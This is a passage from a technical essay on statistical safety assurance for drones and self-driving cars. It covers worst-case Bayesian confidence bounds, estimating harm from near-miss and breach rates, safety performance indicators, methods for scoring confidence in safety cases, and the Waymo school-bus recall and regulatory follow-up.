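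In the extreme case, Λ is 1 and the first outcome decides all the others. A system with a failure probability of 0.001 then has a 99.9% chance of passing every test, whether there are ten tests or ten million. Suppose the drone's assessor gives positive correlation a prior probability of 1%. The worst prior puts all of that 1% on a system with a failure probability just above 0.001 and perfect correlation:

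| Clean encounters | Worst-case confidence, independence assumed | Worst-case confidence, 1% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 830 | 95.0% | 94.4% |
| 4,400 | 99.8% | 98.1% |
| 20,000 | Over 99.9% | 92% |
| 50,000 | Over 99.9% | 38% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.4% |

At first, encounters without a breach raise confidence because they are evidence against an ordinary bad system, which would have had a breach by now. After about 4,400 encounters, they are mainly evidence against the good system. With a breach probability of 0.0001 per encounter, the good system would have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of completing 100,000 encounters without a breach. The perfectly correlated bad system's chance of a clean record does not fall with more encounters, so it becomes the best explanation of the record.

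Perfect correlation could arise if the monitor has stopped working, because it would then produce a clean record of any length. Salako and Zhao mention other possibilities, such as test inputs that are all easy. They advise assessors to find separate evidence against these explanations. For the drone, the operator could stage a few breaches and check that the monitor reports them.

Small doubts about independence can greatly raise the bound on failure probability. In one of their examples, a system passes 100,000 tests. If the tests are assumed to be independent, there is 99% confidence that the system's failure probability is below 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. With a 0.35% prior probability of positive correlation, the bound rises to 0.1, about 2,000 times as high. Salako and Muhammad found the same rise and fall in confidence for their monitor.

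Worst-case confidence doesn't fall to zero if the system might be perfect, because a perfect system also passes any number of tests. If the drone's assessor were 90% confident that breaches were impossible, with the same 1% doubt about independence, worst-case confidence would level off at about 98.9%.

A few failures can also prevent the decline. A record that contains both failures and successes can't come from a system whose first outcome decides all the rest, so confidence can eventually approach certainty again. But each failure greatly increases the number of failure-free trials needed. If the failures are isolated and the prior belief in positive correlation is at least as strong as the belief that the system met its target, worst-case confidence stays at zero no matter how much more testing is done.

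### Two objections

Salako and Muhammad argue that a worst prior only has to be consistent with the stated evidence, whether or not the assessor believes it. This is their reply to the objection that such priors are too extreme to take seriously, since hardly anyone believes that the drone's breach probability is either exactly 0.0001 or just above 0.001. An assessor who finds the prior absurd can add evidence that rules it out.

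This reply is convincing for a clean record, but less so after several failures. Zhao and colleagues consider a car with 43 fatal crashes and a claim that it is 20% safer than human drivers. A flat prior requires 6.4 billion miles for 95% confidence, while CBI requires 78.9 billion. By then the observed fatality rate would be about a sixteenth of the claimed limit. The worst prior allows only two rates, 10⁻¹⁵ and one just above the limit, and neither comes close to fitting the record. Zhao and colleagues defend the extra miles on grounds of public safety, but ordinary statistics probably give a better answer when there are 43 events to count.

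The other objection concerns where the prior confidence, a, comes from. With CBI, the assessor doesn't have to specify a whole prior distribution, but the result still depends mostly on this one number, which can't be checked against the trials. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) makes the general point that Bayesian estimates are only as reliable as their representation of prior knowledge. Salako and Muhammad recommend using formal methods to elicit expert judgement, as in American nuclear risk assessments, and repeating the calculation for every defensible value of a.

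Past mistakes suggest that *a* should not be very close to 1. Bishop and colleagues recall that early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. Early in a system's operation, even a little doubt can largely determine the upper limit on its risk. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) considers an aircraft that almost certainly has an accident probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per flight. If there is a 1% chance that this claim is wrong, and the probability could then be as high as 10⁻³, the upper limit on the risk of the next flight is about 10⁻⁵. Proving a figure lower than 10⁻⁹ would hardly change that limit.

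They suggest that companies and regulators study how often past safety claims turned out to be wrong, and by how much. If one in five comparable claims had been wrong, the drone's assessor would have reason to set *a* at 0.8 instead of 0.9, and the drone would need 1,731 clean encounters instead of 830.

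## From violation rates to the probability of harm

The 830 clean encounters that the drone's assessor needed were evidence about breaches. A target level of safety usually concerns collisions or injuries, so the safety case also needs to know how often a breach leads to harm:

risk per encounter = breach rate × probability of harm given a breach × severity

Flags supply only the first factor, the breach rate. Suppose, again using invented figures, that the drone breaches its 10 m limit in 1.06% of encounters, one breach in 1,000 ends in a collision, and a collision causes 0.02 serious injuries on average. The risk is then about 2 × 10⁻⁷ serious injuries per encounter.

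Engineers need to calculate the risk from each kind of breach separately, then add the results. If 100 of 106 breaches involve gulls and six involve light aircraft, those six may account for nearly all of the risk.

The calculation also works backwards, from an acceptable rate of harm to an acceptable rate of violations. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how the car standard ISO 21448 does this, using the example of a car that brakes unnecessarily. The braking causes injury only if another car is close behind, its driver fails to react in time, and the impact is hard enough to hurt someone. Dividing the acceptable rate of injury by the probabilities of these three conditions gives the acceptable rate of unnecessary braking.

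For the drone, suppose an authority accepts one serious injury per ten million encounters. A tenth of breaches involve an aircraft with people on board, 1% of those end in a collision, and a tenth of the collisions cause a serious injury. The drone can then breach its limit at most once per 1,000 encounters, and its actual rate is ten times that. But Betschinske and colleagues warn that such probabilities can depend on the system, particularly if it drives all the time and so influences which situations it gets into.

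### The limit of counting

The most obvious way to estimate h, the probability that a breach causes harm, is to count the harmful breaches. The corrected record contains about 106 breaches in 10,000 encounters. Suppose none of them caused harm. The probability of 106 harmless breaches is (1 − h)¹⁰⁶, which falls to 5% when h is about 0.028, so this is the 95% upper bound on h. Multiplying it by the breach rate of 0.0106 gives an upper bound on the probability of harm of about 3 in 10,000 encounters.

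An operator who had never heard of breaches would get the same answer. For 10,000 encounters without harm, the 95% upper bound is also about 3 in 10,000. The number of breaches cancels out, because with no harm in n trials the bound is roughly 3/n:

(3 / 106) × (106 / 10,000) = 3 / 10,000

Widening the limit to 20 m might produce 1,000 harmless breaches and a much lower bound on harm per breach, but the bound on harm per encounter would stay the same. Counting harm per encounter directly is slightly better than estimating it through breaches, because the direct count includes harm without a prior breach and doesn't depend on the monitor's error rates.

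A Bayesian calculation with a flat prior gives almost the same bound. Jeffreys' prior, a common choice when no prior knowledge is assumed, lowers it to about 1.9 in 10,000 with the same flight data. Betschinske and colleagues point out that this prior puts more weight near zero than a flat one does. They recommend the flat prior until there is a generally accepted method for building expert knowledge or data from earlier systems into a prior.

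With a flat prior, however, breach counts add nothing to the count of harm-free encounters. They become useful only with outside knowledge about h. Suppose evidence from similar drones justifies a Beta(1, 999) prior for h, which has a mean of 0.001. The 106 harmless breaches change it to Beta(1, 1105), with a 97.5% upper limit of 0.0033. The corresponding limit on the breach rate was 178 in 10,000. Multiplying the two limits gives about 6 in 100,000, a fifth of the bound from counting harm-free encounters, with an overall confidence of at least 95%. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the evidence about other drones, so the safety case must include evidence that they are similar enough.

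### Near-miss ratios

The best-known source of outside knowledge is Herbert Heinrich's ratio from the 1930s. He concluded from about 50,000 industrial incidents that there were 300 near misses and 29 minor injuries for every major injury. An operator who took this literally would estimate about a third of a major injury from 106 harmless breaches. That estimate would change if the operator changed the limit from 10 m to 20 m.

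Yorio and Moore (2018) note in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* that Heinrich's original data are no longer available, so nobody can check his ratio. They also report critics' argument that severe accidents often have different causes from minor ones and happen without warning. *Is the Principle of a Stable Heinrich Ratio a Myth?* found that the ratios varied markedly in hospital emergency attendances and medication errors, and changed systematically in British road accident data.

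A weaker claim is that places with more minor incidents also have more deaths. Yorio and Moore tested this on 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012. Each reportable incident without an injury, such as a roof fall or a fire, raised the odds of a death at the same mine in the following year by 8%. After they controlled for hours worked and for other types of incident, the increase was only 2%. Much of the original association seems to arise because large mines have more incidents of every kind, including deaths.

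Their data also show how much a ratio depends on reporting rules. The mines reported 22,140 incidents without an injury but 99,643 injuries that led to lost working days, so the triangle is inverted between these two levels. Mines must report only certain serious kinds of non-injury incident, and a stricter or looser rule would have changed the ratio even if the same incidents had occurred.

The 2% increase is evidence that incident counts can help identify dangerous mines. It doesn't show that halving a mine's incidents will halve its deaths, which is closer to what a drone operator wants to know.

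### Near mid-air collisions

Aviation defines a near miss more precisely. In a near mid-air collision, two aircraft are less than 500 ft apart horizontally and less than 100 ft apart vertically at the same time. *Remote ID for separation provision and multi-agent navigation* (2023) traces these distances to pilots' estimates in about 4,500 near misses in 1968. *A Quantitatively Derived NMAC Analog for Smaller Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Weinert, Alvarez and colleagues) attributes the current combination to a 1983 study of an onboard collision-avoidance system, for which aircraft size was a main consideration.

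The traditional assumption is that at most one in ten near mid-air collisions is an actual collision. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) also puts this probability below 0.1. For air taxis, *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing* (2023) uses about 0.005 and multiplies it by the number of near mid-air collisions and by a factor for avoidance equipment. With 1,000 near mid-air collisions and equipment that prevents 90% of them, the expected number of collisions would be 1,000 × 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.5. This assumes that the equipment also prevents 90% of actual collisions.

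The probability depends heavily on the size of the aircraft. Weinert and colleagues count a collision when the horizontal miss distance is less than the average of the two wingspans and the vertical one is less than the average of the two heights. If miss distances are spread evenly, two drones 3 ft wide and 1 ft high collide in

(3 / 500) × (1 / 100) = 0.00006

of their near mid-air collisions, far less than one in ten. The paper therefore proposes smaller volumes for encounters between drones. The smallest, 50 ft by 15 ft, restores the traditional figure of about 10%, but for a mix of drones with wingspans of up to 25 ft. The two small drones would still collide only 0.4% of the time.

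All of these calculations for drones assume that neither aircraft tries to avoid the other. A drone that swerves will have a different pattern of miss distances, so its operator can't simply apply a conditional probability from aviation to breaches of a 10 m limit.

### Simulating what could have followed

Simulation can estimate the harm per breach for a particular system. Engineers take each recorded breach, vary details that could have been different, such as the other aircraft's speed or the moment when the drone reacted, and count how many variations end in a collision. If 106 breaches with 1,000 variations each produced 53 collisions in total, the estimate would be 0.0005 collisions per breach.

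Any error in the simulation carries over into the estimate. He and colleagues warn that differences between simulated and real behaviour can lead to an underestimate of risk. In *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model*, Underhill, Maki and colleagues (2023) knowingly simulated pilots who were too good at avoiding other aircraft, because they knew an aircraft's exact position and speed once they had seen it. The aim was to set a standard for drones, and overestimating the pilots' ability makes that standard stricter. Using the same simulated pilots to calculate a drone's own collision risk would make the drone look safer than it is.

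Crashes are particularly hard to simulate. In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) used simulated drivers trained on over 1,000 hours of real traffic. At one junction, the simulated rate of one crash in five hours gave a prediction of 1,752 crashes a year, while police had recorded an average of 0.67. At another, the prediction was 47,304 and the recorded average was 2.67. The simulation produced no crashes at the other three junctions. Liu and colleagues suggest that the training data contained many close calls but hardly any crashes.

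### Extrapolating from the size of the margin

It may be better to extrapolate from near misses if the simulator reproduces them more realistically than crashes, or if the operator has stored the distances from real ones. Salah, Li and Wang (2026), in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, note that a threshold can identify near misses but doesn't show how likely a crash is. With extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about rare large values, analysts fit a curve to the near misses and extend it to the point of collision.

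For the drone, let y be the depth of a breach, meaning how far inside the 10 m limit the other object came. A pass at 7 m has a depth of 3 m, and a collision has a depth of 10 m if both objects are treated as points. For many kinds of data, values beyond a sufficiently extreme threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(depth > y, given a breach) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets the typical depth, and the shape ξ determines how quickly breaches become rarer with depth. When ξ is 0, the formula becomes exp(−y/σ). A positive ξ gives a longer tail, while a negative ξ rules out breaches deeper than σ/|ξ|.

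Suppose the drone breaches the limit in 1% of encounters and σ is 2 m:

| Shape ξ | Breaches deeper than 4 m, out of 100 | Collisions per breach | Collisions per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 | 0.017 | 0.00017 |
| 0 | 14 | 0.0067 | 0.00007 |
| −0.1 | 11 | 0.00098 | 0.00001 |
| −0.2 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

With only 100 breaches, the first three curves would be hard to tell apart, but their collision probabilities differ by a factor of up to 18. If the best estimate of the shape were 0, a rough 95% interval would run from about 1 to 40 collisions per 100,000 encounters. With so few breaches, the method gives a central estimate, which counting harmless encounters can't, but its upper bound is higher than the 30 per 100,000 that counting gives.

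The choice of near-miss measure also matters. Betschinske and colleagues describe studies of ordinary driving that used extreme value theory to predict collision rates consistent with traffic statistics, from much less driving than a conventional test would need, but the accuracy depended strongly on how the researchers measured closeness to a collision. Salah and colleagues report that the time to collision calculated along a single line can differ by about 20% from one that includes turning and vehicle shape, even in critical situations. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) considers near-miss measures reliable for ranking situations by severity but unreliable for estimating absolute risk, since many encounters with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds end safely.

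The extrapolation also assumes that a collision is a more extreme version of an ordinary breach. That is plausible if the drone always detects the other object and sometimes reacts a little late. But suppose that it fails to detect the object in one encounter in 10,000, and a fifth of those encounters end in a collision. These failures would add 2 collisions per 100,000 encounters, twice the total for a shape of −0.1, but would account for at most one of the 100 breaches used to fit the curve.

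### A test against recorded crashes

Liu and colleagues also applied extreme value theory to their simulated drivers' near misses. They simulated five junctions with traffic lights in Leeds, England, for five separate hours each. They fitted the generalised Pareto distribution to the shortest times to collision and compared the predictions with police records from 2021 to 2023, in which each junction averaged between 0.33 and 2.67 crashes a year.

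Fitting each simulated hour separately and averaging the results gave five predictions, all within the 95% intervals for the true crash rates, with an average error of 0.61 crashes a year. Pooling the five hours before fitting reduced the average error slightly, to 0.56, but only three predictions were within the intervals.

This is a much better result than counting simulated crashes, and both versions correctly identified the junction with the most crashes. But it is a weak test of absolute risk, because there were so few crashes that the intervals are wide. At a junction with three crashes in three years, any prediction from 0.21 to 2.92 a year counted as a success. Guessing one crash a year at every junction would have given an average error of 0.53 and fallen within four of the five intervals, although that guess requires crash records, which the method doesn't need.

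The two ways of fitting also gave very different estimates. At one junction, the same simulated traffic gave 1.79 crashes a year when fitted hour by hour and 0.01 when pooled. The calculation extended the result to every hour of the year, although the simulated traffic matched the weekday morning rush.

### Harm without a breach

Even a perfect estimate of harm per breach leaves out harm that occurs without a prior breach of a monitored constraint. Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025), in *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR*, criticise most near-miss models for including only encounters between vehicles. Cars also hit kerbs and barriers, and these collisions make up a large share of severe crashes in which a vehicle leaves the road. They added near misses with kerbs and the central reservation, using data from self-driving cars at 28 sites along a Miami boulevard.

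The two kinds of near miss behaved differently. On stretches between junctions, the risk of a collision between vehicles depended on relative speed, distance and deceleration, but the risk of hitting the roadside was mainly associated with distance. At junctions, none of the vehicle-motion variables had a statistically significant effect on roadside risk. A conversion factor from one kind of near miss would therefore be a poor guide to the other.

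The drone could likewise lose a motor and fall on someone without coming within 10 m of anything in the air beforehand. The full sum needs a separate term for each such route to harm:

total risk = Σ (breach rate × harm per breach × severity) + risk without a monitored breach

Breach counts don't limit the last term, so the operator has to estimate it from other evidence, such as motor failure rates, or fall back on the count of harm-free flights.

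### Tuning to the indicator

The link between breaches and harm can also weaken because developers try to reduce the number of flags. Suppose that 90 of the drone's 100 breaches per 10,000 encounters are shallow passes by objects it has seen, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of harm. The other ten happen because it noticed the object late, and each has a 1 in 500 chance. The developers make the drone keep slightly further from objects it has seen, which eliminates 80 of the shallow breaches:

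| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow breaches | 90 | 10 |
| Breaches after late detection | 10 | 10 |
| Expected harmful events | 0.0209 | 0.0201 |
| Harm per breach | 0.0002 | 0.0010 |

Breaches fall by 80%, but harm falls by only 4%. An operator who kept using the old figure for harm per breach would claim that the risk had also fallen by 80%. This can happen without dishonesty, because shallow breaches are the easiest to prevent and the flag counts all breaches equally.

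Tuning can even increase harm. A car that brakes earlier and harder will trigger fewer flags involving the vehicle in front, but drivers behind may hit it more often. If the monitor covers only the area ahead, the recorded violation rate will fall while the car becomes more dangerous.

Extreme value theory has this problem too. Liu and colleagues repeated their simulations with conventional drivers that follow fixed rules for keeping a safe distance and never crash. The shortest times to collision clustered around a few values instead of forming a smooth tail, and the predicted crash rate was either zero or mathematically invalid at every junction. However, other researchers have obtained usable predictions from one of the same rule-based models after adjusting it to real traffic at the junctions they studied. A drone programmed to turn away at exactly 10.5 m could produce a similar cluster,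 and the curve fitted to it would contain no information about objects the drone fails to detect.

The operator can detect some of this by re-estimating the harm per breach after each update and by examining the cause and depth of the remaining breaches. In the example, late detection caused a tenth of the breaches before the change and half of them afterwards.

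## How indicators change belief in a safety claim

The risk model that supports a safety case includes how often violations occur and how much harm each one causes. Engineers disagree about whether a violation makes false or makes less probable a claim in the safety case itself, such as "the drone keeps 10 m away from other objects".

### False or less probable

Under UL 4600, a violated safety performance indicator (SPI) falsifies the claim it is tied to, and someone has to respond. Koopman explains informally in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* that the engineers thought they had covered everything, an unforeseen situation has proved them wrong, and they need to update the argument. The argument as written no longer supports its conclusion, but the system isn't necessarily dangerous. Ratiu and colleagues point out that claims low in the hierarchy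 can fail more often than the top claim, because safety margins and other mechanisms keep a fault in one part from causing a loss.

On the second view, a violation is one observation with a likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule determines how far it shifts belief. Denney and Pai treat the taxiing aircraft's late disengagements this way.

Which view fits depends on how the claim is worded. If the claim is that the drone never comes within 10 m of another object, a breach is impossible under the claim, so one confirmed breach proves the claim false by both logic and Bayes' rule. Judging whether a flagged breach really happened still requires probability, since only 8.7% of the drone's proximity flags were correct in the earlier example.

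No finite record can contradict the claim that the drone breaches its limit at most once in a million operations. If the true rate is exactly one in a million and the SPI permits one breach per million operations, chance alone will produce two or more breaches, and so violate the SPI, in 26% of periods of a million operations. Counting only five or more breaches as a violation cuts this to 0.4%, but a drone with three times the permitted rate would then go undetected in 82% of periods.

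A violation can support a claim about a rate. Suppose the claimed rate is one breach per million operations and the only alternative is ten per million. Two breaches in a million operations violate the SPI, but they are 81 times as probable at the claimed rate as at the alternative. If the alternative is two per million, the same record favours the higher rate by about 1.5 to 1. Engineers can avoid some confusion by making the SPI's claim about the record ("no more than one breach in the last million operations"), which a violation does falsify, and inferring the underlying rate separately.

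### Indicators that check other indicators

Ratiu and colleagues set out an argument whose top claim is that the company's safety management uses SPIs to keep the safety case valid throughout the product's life. Three claims support it: the SPIs cover the safety case well enough, people collect and analyse violations in time, and the responses are adequate. Each is supported by further claims, such as that the leading indicators give enough warning for someone to act and that every violation gets a root-cause analysis.

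Ratiu and colleagues then attack their own argument with eleven challenge claims, such as "the response might be too late". To look for evidence of these failures, they propose eight "meta-SPIs", which monitor how the other SPIs perform. One is the monitor for losses without a lower-level violation. Others look for these patterns:

| Pattern | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| A high-level SPI fails while all those below it hold | The lower SPIs can't predict the problem, and the case needs more of them |
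| An SPI fails again before engineers have analysed its last failure | The analysts can't keep up, so the operator must act at once |
| Nobody can find the cause of a violation | The system needs better diagnostics |
| An SPI fails again after a response | The response didn't work |
| Violations continue under restricted operation | The restrictions need tightening, or the fleet needs grounding |

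The checklist is useful, but Ratiu and colleagues had not yet tried it on a real fleet. It also has the same problem as the one-in-a-million claim. If a response cuts violations from 20 a month to one, the next violation still triggers the fourth pattern, even though the response mostly worked.

### Opinions, fusion and a penalty

Herd and Heinemann try to combine the two views. They want a record without violations to raise confidence gradually, as in Bayesian updating, and any violation to lower it immediately. Their method uses Subjective Logic, the calculus behind CUBICS. An opinion about a claim consists of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. With r successes and s failures,

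b = r / (r + s + 2)

d = s / (r + s + 2)

u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

With the usual neutral starting point, each opinion corresponds to a Beta(r + 1, s + 1) distribution, whose mean serves as the estimate.

Their example is a neural network that detects traffic cones in construction zones. In testing, it detected 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. During simulated driving, a monitor checks each camera frame and records a violation if the network misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. Ten frames make up a window. A window with two violations has eight successes and two failures, so the opinion about the SPI is:

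- belief: 8/12 = 0.667
- disbelief: 2/12 = 0.167
- uncertainty: 2/12 = 0.167

The first step of the update, cumulative fusion, adds the counts. The total becomes 2,342 successes and 108 failures, and the estimate falls from 0.9562 to 0.9556. Even a window with ten violations would lower it only to 0.952. The estimate would fall below 0.90 only after 138 consecutive windows with two violations each. Adding counts can also raise the estimate after a bad window, as eight good frames out of ten would have done if it had started at 0.6.

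Herd and Heinemann therefore add a penalty. Disbelief in the SPI becomes a challenge to the claim, which moves some of the claim's belief to disbelief and leaves the uncertainty unchanged. They describe the penalty as proportional to the belief in the challenge but give no formula. If the penalty moves exactly that share, the window above moves a sixth of the belief, which falls from 0.955 to 0.796. A clean window after that brings no penalty but raises belief only to 0.797, and getting back to 0.955 would take about 870 clean windows in a row.

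In the simulated drives, belief dropped after violations and recovered slowly. Uncertainty shrank as frames accumulated, although some remained after a short night-time drive. The rule therefore behaves as Herd and Heinemann intended, but the drives don't test whether the penalty is the right size.

### What the penalty costs

The result is no longer a posterior probability, and Herd and Heinemann call their method "explicitly non-Bayesian". Suppose every window contains two violations, so that the network satisfies the SPI in 80% of frames. Adding counts would eventually give an estimate of 0.80. With the proportional penalty, belief would be 0.39 after five windows and 0.16 after ten, and would keep falling towards zero. This decline makes sense if the number expresses belief that the network is good enough. But then the number can't also estimate how often the network succeeds, so it can't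 be used in a risk model.

The proportional penalty also breaks the method's rule that violations must never raise belief in a claim. If a claim started with a belief of 0.2, no disbelief and an uncertainty of 0.8, the same window would raise its belief to 0.57, because the eight good frames outweigh the penalty.

An estimate of a rate differs from belief in a claim about that rate, but the method treats them as the same even before it applies the penalty. The test results make it practically certain that recall (the share of cones detected) is above 0.90 and very improbable that it is above 0.97, yet the opinion has a belief of 0.956 whether the safety case requires 0.90 or 0.97. A Bayesian could instead calculate the probability that recall is above a required 0.95. This probability is fairly responsive to violations without any penalty. It starts at 93% and, when the windows' counts are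 added as before, falls to about 90% after one window with two violations and to about 50% after ten.

Strictly, adding those counts is invalid, because the test counted cones and the monitor counts frames. A frame with 20 cones counts as a success even if the network misses nine of them. If recall dropped to 0.55 and the misses were spread evenly across frames, the SPI might never fail, and belief in the safety claim would rise. The monitor also counts a frame with no cones as a success, so driving on a road without cones increases confidence in cone detection. The taxiing example has the same flaw.

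The method also assumes that windows are independent. In one simulated scene, the network missed several cones, probably because they hid one another. Such a group can stay in view for several windows, so the method would penalize one event several times. Herd and Heinemann leave this problem to future work.

A simpler remedy might be to give the old test results less weight. Herd and Heinemann already add some uncertainty to them, in case the test images were poor. Suppose they raised the uncertainty to 0.1 (an invented figure). The 2,440 cones would then count as only 18 observations, and adding the bad window would lower the estimate from 0.91 to 0.87. The result would still be a Beta distribution, though someone would have to justify the lower weight.

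### Whether an argument should have a number

Engineers need a way to combine opinions about single claims into an opinion about the top claim. According to Nešić and colleagues, Graydon and Holloway examined twelve proposed methods by reproducing the published examples, altering the safety cases, and checking whether the belief values changed as they should. For every method whose examples they could reproduce, at least one alteration produced an unrealistic value.

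A Bayesian network needs the probability that a conclusion is true when one of its premises is false. People can rarely estimate this reliably, and if they set it too high, belief in the conclusion stays high even after a crucial premise turns out to be false. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche, 2015) gives a formula that shows how a claim can keep some support in this way. If a claim rests on two premises, each with a weight of 0.5, confidence is 0.5 when both have full support and falls only to 0.25 when one loses all support. Guiochet and colleagues expected this, because weights below 1 mean that the claim doesn't strictly need both premises.

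Nešić and colleagues respond by calculating only a lower limit, which counts the cases where every premise is true and ignores the rest:

belief in conclusion ≥ P(all premises true) × P(conclusion true | all premises true)

They also define what it means for a claim to be true and for evidence to support it, which none of the twelve methods did. When they repeated Graydon and Holloway's alterations, the values changed as expected. This is encouraging, but they designed the method with those alterations in mind, so new alterations would be a better test.

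A lower limit on confidence in the top claim falls as the argument gains premises. With 100 independent premises, each 99% certain, it can't exceed 37%. Laxman and colleagues use a different calculus but also multiply. In their construction-zone example, five bottom-level beliefs between 0.2 and 0.8 give a belief of 0.017 in the top claim. This doesn't mean there is a 1.7% chance that the car is safe. Laxman and colleagues use the numbers to find the claims that need more work. Guiochet and colleagues defend numerical confidence on similar grounds, though they admit it is "controversial".

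Researchers also disagree about how to treat false premises. Nešić and colleagues argue that if a conclusion can be true without one of its premises, the argument didn't need that premise. Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A Deductive Approach to Safety Assurance*, instead treat this possibility as a separate claim about resilience. Their traffic-sign detector assumes a working camera, but a monitor should switch the function off if the camera fails. Suppose the assumption holds with a probability of 0.9, and the system is safe with a probability of 0.98 if it holds and 0.7 if it doesn't. The overall probability that the system is safe is 0.952, while counting only the case where the assumption holds gives a lower limit of 0.882. A system with several barriers should get credit for the difference if someone can justify the 0.7.

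Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby give doubts a larger role in their approach, Assurance 2.0. Developers record every reason they can find why the argument might be wrong, investigate each one, and either resolve it or explicitly accept it as a residual doubt. They should stop only when no credible new information would change the decision. Assurance 2.0 uses probabilities, for instance to judge the weight of evidence, but they can't make up for a gap in the logic. A violation is a new doubt that 2,334 earlier successes don't resolve, so someone has to find out why the network missed the cones.

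Supporters of numbers can reply that some doubts always remain, and that deciding whether they are small enough to accept is a quantitative judgement. A claim about one breach in a million operations also can't be settled without counting. The critics' best answer is that a high number can hide a gap that everyone knows about. Numbers seem easiest to defend for claims about rates, because further operation can show that an estimate was wrong, whereas few people could say what record would show that a 90% belief that a hazard list is complete was too high.

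### When to act, and who decides

The less an action costs, the weaker the belief needed to justify it. Suppose grounding the drones for a week costs $50,000, and flying on with a real fault would cause $1 million of harm. Grounding is worthwhile if the probability of a fault is above 5%. A $1,000 investigation that would find the fault is worthwhile above 0.1%. This is a good reason to follow UL 4600 and respond to every violation, even one that only slightly changes the probability that the claim is true.

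Ratiu and colleagues list possible restrictions ranging from lower speeds, to keeping vehicles out of certain areas, to grounding the fleet. The time available to respond depends on fleet size as well as the increase in risk. If a fault causes one injury per million km and each car drives 300 km a day, 100 cars will cause an injury about every 33 days, and 10,000 cars about every eight hours.

Herd and Heinemann expect different people to use the same opinions differently. Fleet operators could add human oversight or exclude certain scenarios when disbelief passes a limit, engineers could collect new training data, and regulators might prefer periodic summaries. They suggest acting only after a drop in confidence has lasted for some time, to avoid constant switching back and forth. Waiting is sensible for retraining, but it gives up much of the speed the penalty was supposed to provide.

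UL 4600 is a voluntary standard. According to Ratiu and colleagues' account of the 2023 edition, a company that follows it must include SPIs in the safety case, collect data on violations and use that data to improve the product. It must also record which product version each set of SPI data came from. Without that record, nobody could compare violation rates before and after an update. Once in force, the UN regulations will make monitoring after deployment compulsory in the countries that apply them.

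In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect has to report it and carry out a recall. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate and demand information. Failing to answer NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), which it sent to Waymo about the school buses, can bring fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

### The school-bus violations

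Waymo gave its account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The August 2025 software release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and the car drove on. Field monitoring found the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then continued before the bus had retracted its stop arm. In October, engineers investigated a rising rate of such events and found the cause.

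NHTSA's investigation also started from an event on 22 September, in Atlanta, but the agency learned of it from one media report. The opening summary, NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists no report from the manufacturer. A federal order requires companies to report certain crashes, but this car hadn't hit anything. Because Waymo's system had driven over 100 million miles and was adding about two million a week, NHTSA judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened. This informal probabilistic inference from a single violation was right, as Waymo later linked 12 citations to the fault, the earliest from 25 September.

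On 30 October, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to release an urgent fix, which reached all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. By then, eight weeks had passed since the first known event, or about 16 million miles of driving at the rate NHTSA gave. The Austin school district had asked Waymo to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times, and Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, asked whether it would, but Waymo kept the cars running. On 2 December, its Safety Board considered factors including how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and decided on a recall.

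The next day, NHTSA sent an information request asking how many times each car had met a stopped school bus, the denominator missing from the public counts. It also asked how Waymo had learned of each incident, and which processes could lead the company to ground the fleet or change the ODD.

Because the update took until 17 November to reach every car, some or all of the five Austin violations after Waymo's letter of 5 November may have involved cars still running the old software. This makes them weaker evidence against the fix than they seemed.

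A later violation had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes a Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car sent a query to a remote assistant about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This violation falsifies the claim that Waymo's cars remain stopped for school buses, but it is not evidence against the narrower claim that Waymo had corrected the fault in its prediction software. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so the car might look unremarkable in a comparison with human drivers.

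In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In Ratiu and colleagues' terms, this is a meta-SPI for a response that didn't work.

Most of the school bus incidents that NHTSA counted came after Waymo's software fix, but we can infer little about the rate from that. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, while about nine months of school have passed since the fix. If the count covers that whole period and the cars met buses equally often before and after the fix, most incidents would have come after it even if the rate had fallen by three-quarters. NHTSA is keeping the total confidential (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents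 It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026), so outsiders can't check whether the rate fell. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

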